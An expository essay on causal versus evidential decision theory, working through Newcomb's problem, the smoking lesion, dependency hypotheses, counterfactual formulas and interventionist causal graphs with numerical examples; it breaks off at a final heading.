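# Causal decision theory, misleading correlations and reliable predictors

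## Two problems that pull in opposite directions

Causal decision theory (CDT) says that a rational agent values an act by the outcomes it would cause. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), says that she values an act by the outcomes she should expect given that she performs it. The two theories usually rank acts alike, because an act is mostly a sign of what it causes. They disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not influence, and philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969. Much of the argument concerns two imagined choices. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has filled a box according to a forecast of the agent's choice, and many people think she should choose with that forecast in mind. In the smoking lesion, a hidden condition produces both a habit and a disease, and nearly everyone thinks she should ignore the correlation between them. It is not obvious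 what justifies holding both opinions.

### Acts, states, credences and utilities

In decision theory, acts are the options open to an agent. States are the ways the world might be that affect how her acts turn out, defined so that exactly one of them is actual. Her credence in a state is her degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1. An act and a state together determine an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number for how much she wants it.

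Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The states are passing and failing. Passing has utility 1 if she has studied and 5 if she has not, since studying is no fun. Failing has utility −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has not. In either state, she is better off not having studied. An act that does better than another in every state *dominates* it, so by dominance she should not study. This is plainly bad advice, because studying makes her more likely to pass. Suppose her credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Weighting each utility by the matching credence and adding the results gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

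Those averages come from the evidential formula. Write Cr(S | A) for the agent's credence in state S on the supposition that she performs act A, and U(A & S) for the utility of the outcome. The evidential value of the act is then

V(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × U(A & S),

where the sum runs over all the states. No causal notion appears anywhere in it. That does no harm in the exam case, where the credence in passing rises with studying because studying helps.

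### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes, and she keeps whatever she finds. Some time before, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. If it expected her to take only the opaque box, it put the million inside; if it expected her to take both, it left the box empty. She knows all of this, she cares only about the money, and she knows that such forecasts have nearly always been right. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box. Nozick added that if the predictor foresees that she will choose at random, such as by tossing a coin, it leaves the opaque box empty.

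The predictor's accuracy needs a more precise definition than "nearly always right". In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) uses a single accuracy R, the probability that the prediction is right, and requires it to be the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Without that requirement, a predictor with no skill could have a high R. If 95 in 100 people take one box, for example, a predictor who forecast one box for everybody would be right 95% of the time.

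With utility proportional to money, the evidential formula gives

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0 = 1,000,000R

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R).

At R = 0.9, the values are 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Taking one box has the higher value whenever R exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a fair coin. The threshold exceeds one half by the small prize divided by twice the large one, which is a tiny amount when the prizes are a thousand and a million. Even if the large prize were only ten times the small one, an accuracy above 0.55 would be enough.

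Against this stands the dominance argument, which needs only the payoffs:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. Schwarz adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or holds the million. The agent can therefore follow the advice without waiting for the signal, and she seems to have the same reason to take both boxes even if there is no friend.

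A one-boxer can answer that the student with the exam also had a dominant option, and that choosing it was a mistake. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), David Schmidtz and Sarah Wright also set out the same payoffs in a different table, with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". Taking one box then yields $1,000,000 or nothing, taking both yields $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. Both tables describe the payoffs accurately, so anyone who relies on dominance needs a rule for which columns are legitimate.

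Nozick had considered such a rule, which would allow dominance reasoning only where the probabilities of the states are the same whichever act the agent performs. The rule would rescue the student, but it would also rule out the dominance argument for taking both boxes. He gave it up because of a case about a man who does not know who his father is, as he explained in a reply to readers that filled Martin Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in *Scientific American*.

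### The smoking lesion

Nozick imagined a man whose father is either S, who died in his thirties of an inherited disease, or T, who did not carry the gene. Anyone who inherits the gene dies of the disease and also inherits a leaning towards the scholarly life. The man somewhat prefers being an academic to being a professional baseball player, but choosing graduate school would be a sign that S was his father, so he picks baseball to avoid dying young. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild" and supposed that everyone would agree. Who the father was depends on the career in the sense of probability, because learning the choice should change anybody's estimate. But the choice has no influence on who the father was, and Nozick concluded that influence determines whether dominance applies.

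The smoking lesion has the same structure and has become the standard example. It echoes a suggestion tobacco companies made in the 1950s, that a common genetic cause explained why smokers got more cancer. The version most often discussed is from Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005). Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She knows that smoking and lung cancer are strongly correlated, but only because a certain condition tends to cause both. Smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, both among people with the condition and among people without it. The condition thus *screens off* smoking from cancer: once someone knows whether Susan has it, her smoking carries no further information about the disease. Susan does not know whether she has the condition. She prefers smoking to not smoking, whether or not she is going to get cancer.

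Schwarz supplies illustrative utilities:

| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 | −9 |
| Do not smoke | 0 | −10 |

Smoking is better by 1 in each column. If Susan's credence in cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given not smoking, the evidential value of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of not smoking is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. On this calculation Susan should give up a pleasure that does her no harm. Abstaining would be evidence of better health, but it wouldn't improve her health, because she already either has the condition or lacks it.

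The smoking lesion problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In both, a desirable state (the million in the box, the absence of the lesion) is correlated with the less attractive act but not caused by it. An agent who takes such correlations into account when choosing should take one box and not smoke, while an agent who ignores them should take both boxes and smoke.

### Wanting to smoke and to take one box

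Many people want neither package. Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a book by the evidential decision theorist Arif Ahmed, reports that almost everyone thinks "do not smoke" is the wrong advice in the lesion case, while intuitions about the boxes are notoriously divided. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Nozick's remark that his friends and students split almost evenly over the boxes, with each half thinking the other silly. Of the first 148 readers who sent *Scientific American* an attempted solution, 89 would have taken one box and 37 both. The rest proposed to cheat or rejected the set-up. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 31% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards one box, and about 40% favoured two. These polls did not pair the question with the lesion case, but if almost everyone would smoke, a large share of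 the one-boxers must be willing to smoke too.

Some of those people may be less torn than they look. Anyone who suspects that their choice influences the earlier prediction can take one box on causal grounds, and smoke on causal grounds too. In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, a pair of online experiments, participants imagined a game-show host offering them $1,000. A machine had already paid $1 million into their bank account if it predicted they would refuse. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, which is equivalent to taking one box. In the second, the researchers added a sentence explaining that the machine had based its prediction on information collected about each contestant before the show, and 61 of 92 people took the $1,000. The researchers attribute the reversal to the added sentence, which makes backward causation a less natural reading.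 That is plausible but uncertain, because they also changed the recruitment platform and added comprehension questions, and they had to exclude around 70% of recruits in each experiment. Still, a third of the second group refused the $1,000 after reading how the machine worked.

Some people knowingly defend the mixed view. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an agent who will face both problems in turn, and argue that the agent one would expect to do best takes one box and then smokes. They set this against Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who argued in 1978 that no rational agent can consistently do both. Doing both is consistent only if the cases differ in a relevant way. One candidate is that the predictor was responding to how the agent chooses, while the lesion was there regardless, but it would still have to be shown that this difference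 matters. The likeness between the cases does not settle the question on its own either, as Nozick warned. Whatever makes Newcomb's problem hard and the paternity case easy might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who argues from the parallel must explain why one is harder without giving such a reason.

### Two ways to respect a reliable predictor

Nozick thought that one box is tempting only if the predictor is nearly infallible. If the predictor were right with probability only 0.6, he presumed, everyone would take both boxes. But the evidential formula still favours one box at R = 0.6, where one box is worth 600,000 and two are worth 401,000. Many of the *Scientific American* readers calculated the threshold and said they would take one box at anything above it. Later authors have mostly used more modest figures. Schmidtz and Wright replaced Nozick's "enormous confidence"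 with 90% so that they could do the calculation, and Neal lists several others, including Ahmed, who also use 90%. Neal thinks that Nozick misjudged what people would do at 0.6 and that lower figures make the problem more useful, because practical decisions seldom involve near-perfect forecasts. The arithmetic of EDT can't explain why a reader would take one box at 0.999 and both at 0.6, since it favours one box in both cases.

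To ask that a theory be consistent with the predictor's reliability can mean two things. The *belief requirement* concerns what the agent thinks: once she has chosen, she should give probability R to the prediction having been right, whichever act she chose. In Neal's notation, with C for a correct prediction and B for everything else she knows,

Pr(C | one box & B) = Pr(C | both boxes & B) = R.

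The *payoff requirement* concerns how she fares: agents who follow the theory should do well on average where predictors are reliable.

A good track record is not enough to meet the belief requirement. If the predictor is right about 90% of people, an agent with an odd history may suspect that she belongs to the other 10%, though this is harder to believe if the predictor is right about 99.99%. Neal also describes a population in which everyone uses an unpredictable randomising device, half of them set to take one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart and forecasts the more likely act for each is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But a participant who has set her device to 0.8 can work out that the predictor forecast one box. If the device then selects both boxes, she should be certain that the forecast was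 wrong. The problem as usually posed therefore has to stipulate that she knows nothing about herself that would move her from R.

Given that stipulation, a two-boxer can fully meet the belief requirement. At R = 0.9, she takes both boxes and is then 90% confident that the opaque one is empty. Some of the letter-writers supposed that people who take both must be hoping to outwit the predictor. Nozick corrected them, explaining that someone who accepts the dominance argument expects to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both. But she fails the payoff requirement, because two-boxers average $101,000 and one-boxers average $900,000. Causal decision theorists deny that this counts against taking both boxes.

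A theory can give its followers accurate beliefs about a predictor without helping them profit from it, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a theory might tell people always to take the smallest number of boxes on offer and to treat past success as no guide to a predictor's skill. Its followers would put the chance of a correct forecast at one half and would be badly wrong. They would still average $900,000, because the payout depends on what the predictor expects them to do, not on what they believe about the predictor.

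### The main positions

Causal decision theorists take both boxes and smoke, because they don't count an act as evidence about things it cannot influence. Evidential decision theorists take one box. On the simple calculation they would also refrain from smoking, but many reply that an agent who can already feel her urge to smoke learns nothing more from acting on it. Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it. An agent who follows FDT takes one box and smokes. A conciliatory view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* is that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, although taking both is still the rational act for someone already facing them. Egan rejects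 EDT because of the smoking lesion and CDT because of a different family of cases, and regrets having no third theory to offer. Neal holds that CDT gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem, and that the answer is one box if the predictor works by simulating the agent's thoughts.

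## How the causal formula ignores what an act merely indicates

Nozick concluded from the paternity case that dominance reasoning is sound where the acts have no influence on the states. But in most decisions no act dominates, so a causal theory also needs a formula that values any act by what it would bring about and ignores what it merely indicates. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis published such a formula in the early 1980s. It differs from the evidential formula in a single term, but it gives the intended answers only if the agent divides up the states in the right way.

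### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's states are *dependency hypotheses*. As Rabinowicz (2009) explains in *Letters from Long Ago*, a dependency hypothesis specifies, as fully as possible, how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Exactly one such hypothesis is true. The agent usually doesn't know which one, and her choice doesn't affect which one it is.

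For the student deciding whether to study, passing could depend on studying in four ways. The credences below are chosen to match her earlier ones, which were 0.9 for passing if she studies and 0.2 if she does not.

| Dependency hypothesis | Credence | Study | Do not study |
|---|---|---|---|
| She passes either way | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| She passes only if she studies | 0.7 | 1 | −2 |
| She passes only if she does not study | 0 | −8 | 5 |
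| She fails either way | 0.1 | −8 | −2 |

Not studying no longer dominates studying, because studying is better in the second row. To value an act, the student multiplies each entry in its column by the credence in that row and adds the results. Studying has a value of 0.1 and not studying has a value of −0.6, as before.

In general, with K standing for a dependency hypothesis, the causal value of an act is

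U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × V(A & K).

Here V(A & K) is the value the agent expects from the act if K is true. It averages over whatever K leaves to chance. The evidential value, written out over the same hypotheses, is

V(A) = Σ Cr(K | A) × V(A & K).

The only difference is that Cr(K) replaces Cr(K | A). In the exam case the two are equal, because deciding to study gives the student no evidence about which row she is in. They differ when an act is a sign of a hypothesis it does not influence. In a remark that Neal quotes, Lewis called it essential to use the unconditional credences, since using the conditional ones would mean counting the act's value as a sign again.

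Skyrms described the states slightly differently, as full specifications of the factors outside the agent's influence that causally affect how her acts turn out. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow proves that, under fairly mild conditions, an act has the same value whether it is calculated with Lewis's hypotheses or Skyrms's. The main conditions are that each hypothesis together with an act fixes the chances of the outcomes, and that the agent has no foreknowledge of how chance events will turn out. Skyrms's description is easier to use for the smoking lesion, because the lesion is one of the factors he describes.

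### The smoking lesion in numbers

Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke; of those who lack it, 20% do. The risk of cancer is 90% with the lesion and 1% without it, whether or not the person smokes. Susan gives smoking a value of +10 and cancer a value of −100. She knows all these figures and has no other clue about her own condition. Her expected values are then:

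| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 − 90 = −80 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Abstain | −90 | −1 |

Out of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion and 160 of them smoke. Another 160 smokers come from the 800 who lack it. Half of all smokers therefore have the lesion, compared with 40 of the 680 abstainers, or 5.88%. These are the credences that go into the evidential formula:

V(smoke) = 0.5 × (−80) + 0.5 × 9 = −35.5

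V(abstain) = 0.0588 × (−90) + 0.9412 × (−1) ≈ −6.2.

The causal formula uses Susan's credence in the lesion before she takes her own choice into account, which is 0.2 for both acts:

U(smoke) = 0.2 × (−80) + 0.8 × 9 = −8.8

U(abstain) = 0.2 × (−90) + 0.8 × (−1) = −18.8.

Both calculations use the same four values from the table. Only the credence in the lesion has changed, from 0.5 for one act and 0.0588 for the other to 0.2 for both. When the credence is the same for both acts, smoking leads by 10, the value of the pleasure, and would do so even if the lesion were far more common or far rarer.

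Once Susan has decided to smoke, she should raise her credence in the lesion to 0.5 and expect −35.5, just as an evidential decision theorist would. The figure of −8.8 is therefore not a forecast of how she will fare if she smokes. Under CDT, she can learn from her choice, but what she would learn is not a reason to choose one way or the other.

The formula can also be used when the agent is unsure of the causal structure. In a 1972 letter, published as *Letter to David Lewis*, Stalnaker (1980) imagined a man who thinks two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer equally likely: a shared genetic cause, or smoking causing cancer. To adapt Susan's figures to this case, suppose that on the second explanation smoking itself raises the risk from 6.2% to 45.5%, so that the statistics look the same. If she gives each explanation a credence of one half, the causal value of smoking is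 the average of −8.8 and −35.5, or about −22. The causal value of abstaining is the average of −18.8 and −6.2, or −12.5, so she should abstain. Smoking has the higher causal value only if her credence that it causes cancer is below about 25%. The evidential values stay at −35.5 and −6.2 whatever her credence, because the correlation is equally strong on either explanation. As Schmidtz and Wright point out, we only know that the evidential calculation goes wrong in the lesion case because the story stipulates that smoking is harmless.

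### The version with counterfactuals

Stalnaker's letter also contained an earlier causal formula, which Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed in a paper first published in 1978. They start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. Write A □→ S for the counterfactual conditional "if she were to do A, S would obtain". The value of an act is then

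U(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ S) × U(A & S),

where U(A & S) is, as before, the utility of an outcome. The probability of a conditional has taken the place of the conditional probability Cr(S | A). Susan may think cancer likely given that she smokes and still think it no more likely that she would get cancer if she smoked than if she abstained. Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would count the first of these thoughts as a reason to abstain.

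When every act has a determinate outcome, the two causal formulas agree. Each row of the exam table is then equivalent to a pair of conditionals, one about studying and one about not studying. The student's credence that she would pass if she studied is the sum of her credences in the first two rows, 0.9.

The counterfactual formula can fail when outcomes depend on chance. In Gallow's example, a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. Then neither "she would lose $99" nor "she would lose $100" is true, and an agent who knows this gives each a credence of zero. The formula therefore values the bet at zero, no worse than declining it. Lewis's hypotheses can instead specify the chances that each act would produce, which gives the bet a value of −$99.50. The same problem arises in Susan's case if there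 is no fact about whether someone with the lesion would be among the 90% who fall ill.

Lewis thought that causal decision theorists differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. Rabinowicz thought this understated their differences, one of which affects how much the formula ignores. Suppose an agent is sure that an act would start a process with an even chance of a good result, but has a hunch that the good result will come if she acts. In Lewis's formula, V(A & K) depends on her credences given the act, so the hunch can raise the act's value. Howard Sobel's version weights the results by their chances alone, so the hunch makes no difference. Lewis's formula therefore ignores what an act indicates about which hypothesis is true, but it can still count what the act indicates about the outcome within a hypothesis. Lewis had no firm view about such cases and thought them much harder for decision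 theory than Newcomb's problem.

### The two boxes

The million could depend on the agent's choice in four ways, like the student's pass. The story rules out two of them, because nothing she does now can affect the contents of the opaque box. The remaining hypotheses are that the million is there whatever she does and that it is missing whatever she does. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, writes them as two causal models that differ only in their probabilities, and notes that the formula of Lewis and Skyrms already favours two boxes. With c for her credence that the million is there,

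U(one box) = c × 1,000,000 + (1 − c) × 0 = 1,000,000c

U(both boxes) = c × 1,001,000 + (1 − c) × 1,000 = 1,000,000c + 1,000.

Taking both boxes comes out 1,000 ahead for every value of c, so the agent doesn't need to know c to choose. In some other decisions, the recommended choice depends on c.

These two lines don't include the predictor's accuracy R, although R has a large effect on c. Suppose R is 0.9 and the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. Then c is 0.5, and the values are 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both. Once she has decided to take both, c falls to 0.1 and the values fall to 100,000 and 101,000. The last figure is her estimate of what she will get, and it equals the average winnings of two-boxers.

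The causal formula thus lets her meet the belief requirement. Stalnaker pointed out in 1972 that it is rational, after taking both boxes, to bet against the million being there. He saw no reason for regret in that, since a different choice would have changed the fair odds for the bet but not what was in the box.

The figures assume that R is less than 1. If the agent were certain that nobody ever takes one box and finds it empty, V(A & K) would be undefined for that pairing, because it depends on a credence conditional on something she thinks impossible. According to Rabinowicz, Lewis replied that nobody should be absolutely certain of such a thing, since that amounts to resolving never to change one's mind.

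A little doubt that the agent's choice has no effect on the boxes' contents is enough to reverse the advice. Let d be her credence in one of the excluded hypotheses, that the million is there if she takes one box and missing if she takes both. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000d − 1,000 more than taking both, which is positive whenever d is above one in a thousand. Schmidtz and Wright reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic: they would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no bearing on the contents, but only the opaque one if they could not rule out an influence. The predictor's record can therefore affect a causal decision indirectly. If a long enough run of correct forecasts made the agent suspect, even slightly, that choices influence predictions, she could take one box on causal grounds. Newcomb's problem as usually posed rules this out by stipulating that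 she has no such suspicion.

### Which states the formula may use

The advice to take both boxes depends on using "the million is there" and "the million is missing" as the states. If the states are instead "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", the agent's credence in the first is R, whichever act she performs. The two formulas differ only in that the causal one uses Cr(K) and the evidential one uses Cr(K | A), and these are equal whenever the act carries no information about K. With these states, the formulas therefore give the same values, which at R = 0.9 are 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both.

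*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes the whole dispute as one over how the states must be independent of the acts. Both camps can multiply utilities by unconditional credences in the states, and both agree that the states must be independent of the acts in some sense. EDT requires probabilistic independence, meaning that learning the act would not change the agent's credence in the states, while CDT requires causal independence. The evidential formula with conditional credences needs no such rule, because it gives the same answer for either pair of states. Lewis's formula needs one, which his definition of a dependency hypothesis provides.

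"The prediction is right" fails that definition in two ways. First, it doesn't specify how the agent's winnings depend on her choice. It is true if the box is full and she takes it alone, or if the box is empty and she takes both. In the first case the other choice would have brought her $1,001,000, and in the second it would have brought her nothing. Second, her choice affects whether the prediction is right. If the million is already in the box, she makes the prediction right by taking one box and wrong by taking both.

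The calculation goes wrong by giving the column for a correct prediction a weight of 0.9 for both acts. In that column, one box yields $1,000,000 and two yield $1,000, which is what she would win if her choice itself filled or emptied the box. The weighting therefore amounts to treating her as 90% confident that her choice controls the contents. Nothing in the story supports that, and one-boxers do not usually believe it.

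### Does the rule assume its own conclusion?

A one-boxer can object that Lewis chose his states because they lie outside the agent's influence, and that a formula built on such states was bound to recommend taking both boxes. The objection is partly right. The formula rests on two assumptions, only one of which is disputed.

The causal formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent's choice has no influence on the contents of the box. This is an input, like her credences and utilities, and it is given in the story. Most one-boxers accept it too. The second is that a state may keep the same weight across acts only if the agent can't influence it, which restates CDT. Someone who thinks the weights should follow the evidence will reject the calculation at its first line, so the arithmetic can't be an argument against that view.

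Other versions of CDT make the same assumption in a different place. A reader of Gibbard and Harper might reason that if the agent were to take one box, she would be the kind of person who takes one box, so the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would be there. Philosophers call a conditional read this way *backtracking*, because it runs from the act back to its causes and then forward to their other effects. On that reading, her credence in the conditional is R, and the counterfactual formula recommends taking one box. A causal theorist has to rule out this reading, and seems to need the notion of influence to explain why. Gallow notes that Skyrms distrusted ordinary conditionals because they are ambiguous, and preferred to stipulate which factors to hold fixed. In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst concludes that followers of Gibbard and Harper must either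 accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop explaining CDT through counterfactuals.

James Joyce's version does not depend on how one divides up the states, but it still relies on the agent's judgement about what the act influences. That judgement goes into a "causal probability function", which replaces her ordinary credences and gives her view of how likely each possible world would be if she performed the act.

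The rule about states therefore needs other support. The lesion case provides some, because almost everyone agrees that Susan should not give up a harmless pleasure to improve her evidence. Another argument is that an agent who follows EDT would pay not to see inside the opaque box, as an exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows. If she looked, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and a predictor who foresaw this would probably have left the opaque box empty. It is odd for a theory of rational choice to recommend paying to stay ignorant of the fact that matters most to the decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information. Still, a determined one-boxer can reply that people who refuse to look end up richer, for the same reason that one-boxers do. The argument about information will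 persuade only those who already doubt that one-boxers' winnings show their choice to be rational.

The lesion case is thus the stronger support, but it does not show where an agent's influence ends. Nobody disputes what Susan's choice influences there. With a predictor, people can disagree, for instance, about whether the agent controls only her present act or also the way of deciding that the predictor examined. Two people who accept Lewis's formula and agree on R could therefore still give different advice about the boxes.

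## Treating a choice as an intervention

Lewis's formula takes as given the agent's view of what she can influence. Several more recent causal theorists draw that view as a graph and treat the choice as an intervention on it, much as an experimenter tosses a coin to decide who gets a drug and who gets a placebo. The method handles the smoking lesion well, and theorists have also used it to find misleading correlations that do not come from a common cause. Newcomb's problem is harder for it because the predictor can foresee the agent's choice, whereas nobody can foresee the experimenter's coin toss.

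### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows between them, each running from a direct cause to its effect. No chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. In the smoking lesion problem, one arrow runs from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer. No arrow connects smoking and cancer, because neither causes the other.

The *causal Markov condition* links the graph to probabilities. As Stern summarizes it in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, two variables must be independent unless one causes the other, they share a common cause, or both cause something whose value is already known. The causes may be indirect, and the graph must include every common cause. Smoking and cancer can be correlated because the lesion causes both, but they must be independent once we know whether the lesion is present.

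An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Suppose that people who take a certain supplement get a disease less often, but only because people who worry about their health both take the supplement and exercise. In an experiment that Schwarz describes, researchers pay some people to take the supplement and give others a placebo. Taking it is then no longer a sign of exercise, and the correlation should disappear. In the graph, an intervention removes every arrow that points into the variable and leaves the other arrows alone. For Susan, that means:

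```
Observed:       smoking ← lesion → cancer
Intervention:   smoking   lesion → cancer
```

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes Pr(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when an intervention sets the variable X to x. To calculate it in Susan's case, start with the probability of a full combination of values before any intervention:

Pr(lesion) × Pr(smoking | lesion) × Pr(cancer | lesion).

The intervention deletes the middle factor, which corresponds to the removed arrow. With Susan's earlier figures, the probability of cancer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188 whether she intervenes to smoke or to abstain. The ordinary conditional probability of cancer given smoking is 0.455.

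Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, uses the intervention probabilities to calculate expected utility. For Susan, this gives the same values as Lewis's formula. Pearl warns that using ordinary conditional probabilities instead would lead patients to avoid the doctor to make serious illness less probable, and lead people to tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

### One formula for both theories

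Another approach keeps the evidential formula but changes what it conditions on. Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that the two camps differ over whether to condition on an event or on an action to bring that event about. On their account, both camps can agree to maximise expected utility using ordinary conditional probabilities. Causal theorists think a decision is an intervention, while evidential theorists think it is an event with the usual causes. They therefore disagree about what happens when somebody decides rather than about the principles of rational choice.

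To apply this to Susan, add a variable for her intervention:

```
intervention → smoking ← lesion → cancer
```

The intervention doesn't cause cancer, and because it has no causes in the graph, it can't share one with cancer. The two could be correlated only if Susan already knew whether she was going to smoke, since smoking is an effect of both the intervention and the lesion. She doesn't know this while she is still deciding, so the Markov condition makes the intervention independent of cancer. Conditional on the intervention, the probability of cancer is 0.188 for both acts, so the evidential formula recommends smoking.

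Treating a choice as an intervention is appealing partly because it preserves an idea many people find compelling, that one should do whatever makes the desired results most probable. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, cites the philosopher David Papineau, who regards this idea as self-evident.

Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, took up the proposal and extended it to agents with crystal balls or time machines. An example in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causal Models* (2018), shows how close the proposal can bring the two theories. Cheryl sometimes lacks potassium, which makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine. She feels no craving that could alert her to the deficiency. Her probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and 0.12 given that she does not, but if she intervenes, it is 0.26 whether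 or not she eats one. On the simplest version of EDT, she should avoid the banana, though she would enjoy it and it would do her no harm. But if Cheryl knows that she is intervening, she will reject the graph with an arrow from potassium to bananas and accept one without it. In that graph the conditional probabilities equal the intervention probabilities, so EDT also lets her eat the banana. If deliberating agents always had good reason to believe that they were intervening, the two theories would give the same advice.

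### A correlation without a common cause

The third clause of the Markov condition, about known effects, allows a kind of misleading correlation absent from the lesion case. Stern illustrates it with Fiona, who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers and wakes up with food poisoning. Ordinarily, whether lunch was contaminated is no evidence about dinner. But once Fiona knows she is ill, learning that lunch was safe should make her suspect dinner. Her illness is a *collider*, a variable that two arrows point to, and learning its value makes previously independent causes correlated.

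Stern turns this into a decision problem. On Muggsy's planet, two genes each cause shortness. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other to get lung cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short, but not which gene he has. He would find smoking unpleasant and would hate to get cancer.

```
smoking ← smoking gene → short ← cancer gene → cancer
```

Some invented figures show how the correlation arises. Out of 1,000 people, let 90 have only the smoking gene, 90 only the cancer gene and 10 both, and let these 190 be the only short people. Of those with the smoking gene, 80% smoke; of everyone else, 20% do. In the population as a whole, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to have the cancer gene, at 10%. Among short people, they are not:

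| Short people | Number | With the cancer gene |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 98 | 26 (27%) |
| Do not smoke | 92 | 74 (80%) |

If Muggsy does not smoke, he probably lacks the smoking gene, so his height probably comes from the cancer gene. If he hates cancer enough, he should smoke according to the evidential formula, even though he dislikes smoking and it will not protect him. Smoking and cancer have no common cause here, so he would still choose badly if he followed a theory that ignored only correlations due to common causes.

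Treating his choice as an intervention gives the right result. It removes the arrow from the smoking gene to smoking, so his act carries no information about that gene and therefore none about the cancer gene. The probability that he has the cancer gene is 100 in 190, or 53%, whether or not he smokes. Lewis's formula gives the same result because it also uses 53% for both acts. The graphs are more useful for finding such cases than for deciding them. Stern found this one by checking which correlations the Markov condition permits, and knows of no earlier explicit example.

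Treating the choice as an intervention works for Muggsy because his choice does not affect his height. But if an agent already knows about something partly caused by her choice, even an intervention can be correlated with things it does not cause. Stern changes the theory to handle this foreknowledge.

### The predictor and the missing arrow

In Newcomb's problem, the natural common cause is the agent's disposition to take one box or two. It influences her choice, and it influences the prediction through the predictor's evidence about her. The prediction determines the contents of the opaque box.

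```
Observed:       choice ← disposition → prediction → contents
Intervention:   choice   disposition → prediction → contents
```

Her winnings depend on her choice and on the contents, and the intervention keeps the arrows from both to her winnings. Suppose that half of all participants take one box and that R is 0.9. The opaque box is then full half the time. The intervention removes the arrow into the choice, so the probability of the million is 0.5 for either act. Her expected winnings are therefore $1,000 higher if she takes both boxes, as under Lewis's formula.

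Glymour and Meek's reading has a problem here that Lewis's formula avoids. An agent who believes she is intervening believes her choice is independent of the prediction. She should then think the prediction only 50% likely to be right, so she fails the belief requirement. If 80% of participants take one box, the predictor forecasts one box 74% of the time, so an agent who thought she was intervening would give the prediction a 74% chance of being right if she took one box and a 26% chance if she took both. As Stern acknowledges, she knows that the predictor succeeds with people in her position, and she has no reason to consider herself an exception.

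In the earlier case where half of the participants take one box, the evidential formula favours two boxes only if she is more than 99.875% confident that her choice is an intervention. If she is 99% confident of this and 1% confident that her choice has its usual causes, her probability for the million is 0.504 given that she takes one box and 0.496 given that she takes both. The formula then gives 504,000 for one box and 497,000 for two.

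Stern answers for the interventionist who takes both boxes. On this view, a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the graph, and the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. Even an agent who is nearly certain that her choice isn't genuine should disregard that possibility and choose on the assumption that it is. She can then keep accurate beliefs about the predictor, because she no longer has to believe that she is intervening. But she has to choose for a situation that she thinks almost never occurs, in which the predictor has no insight into her choice. Someone who favors one box because the predictor is reliable is unlikely to accept that as a description of her problem.

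### Choices that are not interventions

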